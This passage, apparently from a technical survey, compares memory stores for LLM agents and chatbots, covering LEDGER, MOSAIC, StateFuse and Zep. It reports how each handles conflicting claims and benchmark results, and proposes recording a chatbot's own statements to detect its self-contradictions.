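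Those 45 answers count as wrong only if the user is always right. The researchers wrote the workload and LEDGER together, with the same trust policy in both, so the test shows that LEDGER applies the policy well but not that the policy is good. GPT-4.1 mini dates from April 2025, and a current frontier model with the policy in its prompt could probably apply it to 1,000 tokens of history without a ledger.

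A longer version of the workload simulated 540 days. Full replay fell from 89.4% to 70.5% as old values accumulated, while LEDGER+EP in fallback mode stayed between 89.7% and 96.2%. The history reached only about 4,400 tokens, so the result is evidence about facts that change often rather than about very long transcripts.

LongMemEval is a fairer test because the researchers didn't write it. LEDGER+EP in augment mode matched full replay at 74.8% while using 1% of the text. The margin of error is about six points either way, so one could be somewhat better than the other. Most of LEDGER+EP's score comes from the search, though. Searching the raw turns without a ledger scored 71.4% with almost the same amount of text, so adding the ledger produced seven more correct answers out of 210.

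*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) reports a similar result on LoCoMo. It compares storing conversations as raw three-turn chunks with storing them as extracted facts, which a model updates when new facts replace old ones. The raw chunks scored 4 to 10 points higher with all three search methods tested. Extracting facts can therefore lower scores on ordinary questions about the past.

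The main advantage of LEDGER+EP on LongMemEval is cost. Full replay cost about 4.4 cents per question, while LEDGER+EP cost about 5 cents to process a history and 0.2 cents for each question after that, so it is cheaper from the second question on. These prices assume that the provider charges full price for rereading the same text, but many now give a discount.

LEDGER's failures are also informative. Without the raw turns, it failed 47 of the 512 questions on the development histories:

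| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model didn't connect the question to the right slot | 20 |
| The extractor missed the first statement of a fact, so questions about early dates had no answer | 16 |
| The extractor missed an indirectly worded update, so the answer was out of date | 4 |
| The only source was a guess by the assistant | 2 |
| The ledger supplied the right fact, but the answering model declined to answer | 5 |

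Forty of these 47 failures came from extraction or from matching a question to a slot, the same two steps that cause trouble within a single conversation. None came from applying a rule incorrectly. In one missed update, the only evidence in the text was "build #812 reported by Jenkins", which implies that the project had switched to a build tool called Jenkins. When Islam and colleagues replaced the language model that extracts facts with four hand-written patterns, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 39.5%.

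### Three policies for conflicting claims

LEDGER uses a rule to choose between conflicting values. This takes little compute and is predictable, and the old value remains available for questions about the past. Overwriting the old value makes those questions harder to answer. Islam and colleagues also tested an older release of Mem0, a memory system in which a language model could replace a stored fact with a new one. It answered only 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates, compared with 69 for LEDGER and 74 for full replay.

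Another policy is to check for conflicts with a language model when saving a claim. MOSAIC, a system described by Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, finds the stored entries most similar to the new one and has a model check each for a contradiction. If there is one, the system updates the old entry, rejects the new one or flags both for a person to review. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues write that the system instead keeps both values with their dates and uses the one with higher confidence, so it isn't clear which version they tested.

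MOSAIC detected 33 of 50 errors (66%) planted in medical guidelines on high blood pressure, while the best of six other memory systems detected 7 (14%). This comparison is weak for three reasons. MOSAIC used Qwen3.5-Plus, while the others used the older GPT-4o. The paper gives no count of false alarms. A model could also recognise some of the errors, such as a blood pressure target of 160/100 instead of 130/80, from its medical knowledge without comparing any stored claims.

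Zhao and colleagues attribute about 60% of the misses to conflicting entries that weren't similar enough for the search to bring them together. Grouping claims by subject has the same weakness. Letting a model change entries can also add invented information. On one version of HaluMem, this happened in 2.85% of MOSAIC's updates, compared with 0.42% for the system with the most correct updates.

The third policy is to keep both claims and put off the decision. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a store for groups of agents that work separately and later combine their records. If one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, the store keeps both in a "conflict set". It creates these sets only for exclusive relations. An agent that needs the deadline can choose a date, decline to choose or check with someone, but its choice doesn't change the stored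 claims.

Volkov and colleagues tested StateFuse on 282 questions with conflicting facts. For most of them, the newest fact was correct. Always taking the newest value gave 97.5% accuracy, whether or not the store kept the old one. Declining to answer when the conflict was close lowered accuracy to 64.9%, because it avoided only one wrong answer and lost 92 correct ones.

Caution was more useful in 50 synthetic tasks where the agent could check a limited number of facts before acting. Agents that still had both conflicting values succeeded every time after checking, while agents with only the newest value succeeded 60% of the time. In both tests, a plain list of all the values worked just as well as StateFuse's conflict sets, so the benefit comes from keeping all the claims, which a simple table can do.

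Some conflicts have no right value to choose. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark built from 541 such conflicts in the stored memories of 40 invented people. In 193 of the conflicts, a preference depends on a situation that the question doesn't mention. In 121, someone's habits keep changing back and forth. In the other 227, sources disagree, such as a written insurance policy and a verbal promise of an exception, and it isn't clear which one has authority.

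Fixed rules do badly here because they always choose one of the conflicting values. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote on the preferences, but 28% of the votes were tied and most of the rest had a margin of one. Taking the newest value doesn't help with a habit that is about to change again. Current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were better at noticing a conflict than at asking the question that would settle it.

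Yang and colleagues also turned the memories into conversations and ran them through four memory systems. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. Most of these conflicts aren't contradictions in the sense used here, but a contradiction checker also needs both sides of a conflict. A-Mem and MemOS lost at least part of the conflict in more than half of cases.

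### How conflicts disappear between agents

A claim can also disappear when one agent reports to another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, a study from November 2026, planted 73 conflicting pairs of numbers in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. An agent had to write a report on any warning signs. It worked alone, could hand work to other agents, or had to leave all the reading to them. The table combines two runs with each of three models:

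| Arrangement | Agents read both numbers | Both numbers reached the lead agent | The report identified the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead could delegate | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead had to delegate | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Forced delegation led to more reading but fewer detected conflicts. The workers summarised their own documents and left out figures that looked unremarkable, which is reasonable when the conflicting figure is in another worker's documents. Even when both figures reached the lead, it identified only 17.1% of the conflicts split between workers, compared with 72.2% of those that came from a single worker. The 17.1% is a rough estimate because there were only 35 split cases.

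The agents in this study wrote summaries and had no claim store. A shared store could help, since ordinary code could compare two revenue figures even if the lead agent didn't notice them. But this would work only if each worker recorded figures that seemed unimportant at the time, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. The single agent's result also suggests that relying on the transcript alone is risky. The agent read both numbers in half of the cases but reported fewer than a third of those conflicts, although its instructions didn't specifically mention contradictions.

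### Recording the chatbot's own claims

Most of these stores are meant to help an assistant remember facts about its user or a project. *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, adds to the user's profile only when a model classifies what the user said as a lasting fact about themselves or a request to remember one. *Detecting Patient Information Conflicts through Conflict Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (van Paridon, 2025) adds a conflict check to a diabetes support chatbot, but the check looks for inconsistencies in what the patient reports, such as exercise without the expected fall in blood sugar.

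LEDGER goes further and never lets an assistant message set a value. This guards against an assistant treating its own guesses as facts, which can carry a mistake into every later session, but it also makes the store almost useless for finding the assistant's contradictions. If the museum chatbot were the only source of an opening time, LEDGER would hold both 9 am and 10 am as unconfirmed and never compare them. LEDGER+EP doesn't extract claims from the assistant's messages. On LongMemEval's questions about what the assistant had said, LEDGER alone answered 1 of 30 correctly, compared with 29 when it also had the raw turns.

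A developer could adapt LEDGER's rules to record the chatbot's own claims:

| LEDGER's rule | Version for the chatbot's claims |
|---|---|
| Introduce | Any factual statement by the chatbot opens an entry under the chatbot's name |
| Hold | Not needed, because the entry records what the chatbot said, whether or not it is true |
| Restate | Add the new turn and its wording to the entry |
| Supersede | Keep both entries and send them to a contradiction check |
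| Dispute | Record a different value from the user or a document as a disagreement, under that source's name |

The program has to keep each speaker's claims separate at every step. *CIG* (2026), a method for analysing group discussions, keeps both claims when two people disagree, but when a speaker contradicts their own earlier claim, it replaces the old claim with the new one. This suits tracking each person's current position, but not finding where speakers contradict themselves.

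Each entry also needs a record of where it came from. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant for people who need help remembering things, stores a summary of each memory with the speaker, the time, the exact words and a pointer to the transcript. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a similar memory in which every value has a quote, a date and a history, and a person settles conflicts between sources. Recording the model's version would also help over several months, since a company may replace the model behind a chatbot. Users will still regard the chatbot as the same speaker, but a developer will want to know whether the new model caused a change in its claims.

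The contradiction check must then determine why the value changed. *PreCoMem* (2026) prompts a model to classify an old memory as wrong from the start or true until something changed, such as the user moving house. A change in a chatbot's claims has at least three possible explanations: an open revision, a real change in the world or a contradiction. The chatbot's exact words should show an open revision more reliably than SKG-Eval's keyword filter does. A real change is harder to identify. If the chatbot gave one opening time for the museum in March and another in November, the program may need to check the museum's website to determine whether the hours changed. Without that information, the program should report only a suspected conflict, as MemGraphRAG's prompt specifies when dates are missing.

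In StateFuse, an agent can retract a value everywhere, including in copies that arrive later. This is useful when old records are still spreading between agents. But if a chatbot corrects 9 am to 10 am and then says 9 am again a month later, StateFuse would treat the new claim as already withdrawn. The claim would remain in the full history but be left out of the conflict set. A contradiction checker should instead treat it as a new claim that conflicts with the correction.

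Giving the chatbot access to this record could help it stay consistent with its earlier answers, but it might also repeat an early mistake for months. LEDGER keeps disputed values for audit but never retrieves them, and it is probably safest to treat the chatbot's unconfirmed claims the same way.

### Deployed systems

Two commercial memory systems have some of the parts that a multi-session claim store needs. Mem0 used to ignore many of the assistant's statements, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3rd", but its newer version stores them. It also no longer replaces old facts with new ones but keeps both, according to Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm*.

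That stores both sides of a contradiction but doesn't by itself compare them. An outside review of the open-source code in May 2026, also titled *Mem0*, found that the program looks up similar memories to avoid duplicates and link related entries, then only adds new ones. The program no longer has a model judge whether to update or delete old facts.

Zep, the other system, builds a knowledge graph from conversations. Zep's *adding messages* says that developers can exclude the assistant's messages from the graph, which implies that the graph normally includes them. Excluded messages can still supply context, which Zep says is important when a user's whole message is "Yes". Islam and colleagues describe Zep as recording when each fact was true and using a model to find entries that contradict each other. These functions are most of what a contradiction checker needs, but Zep uses them to keep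 the graph up to date.

No company appears to have documented a deployed system that stores a chatbot's own claims across sessions and reports when they contradict each other, though some may have one privately. Zep seems the easier starting point because it already checks for conflicting entries. A developer would still have to limit the comparison to the chatbot's own claims and have the system report conflicts as well as update the graph.
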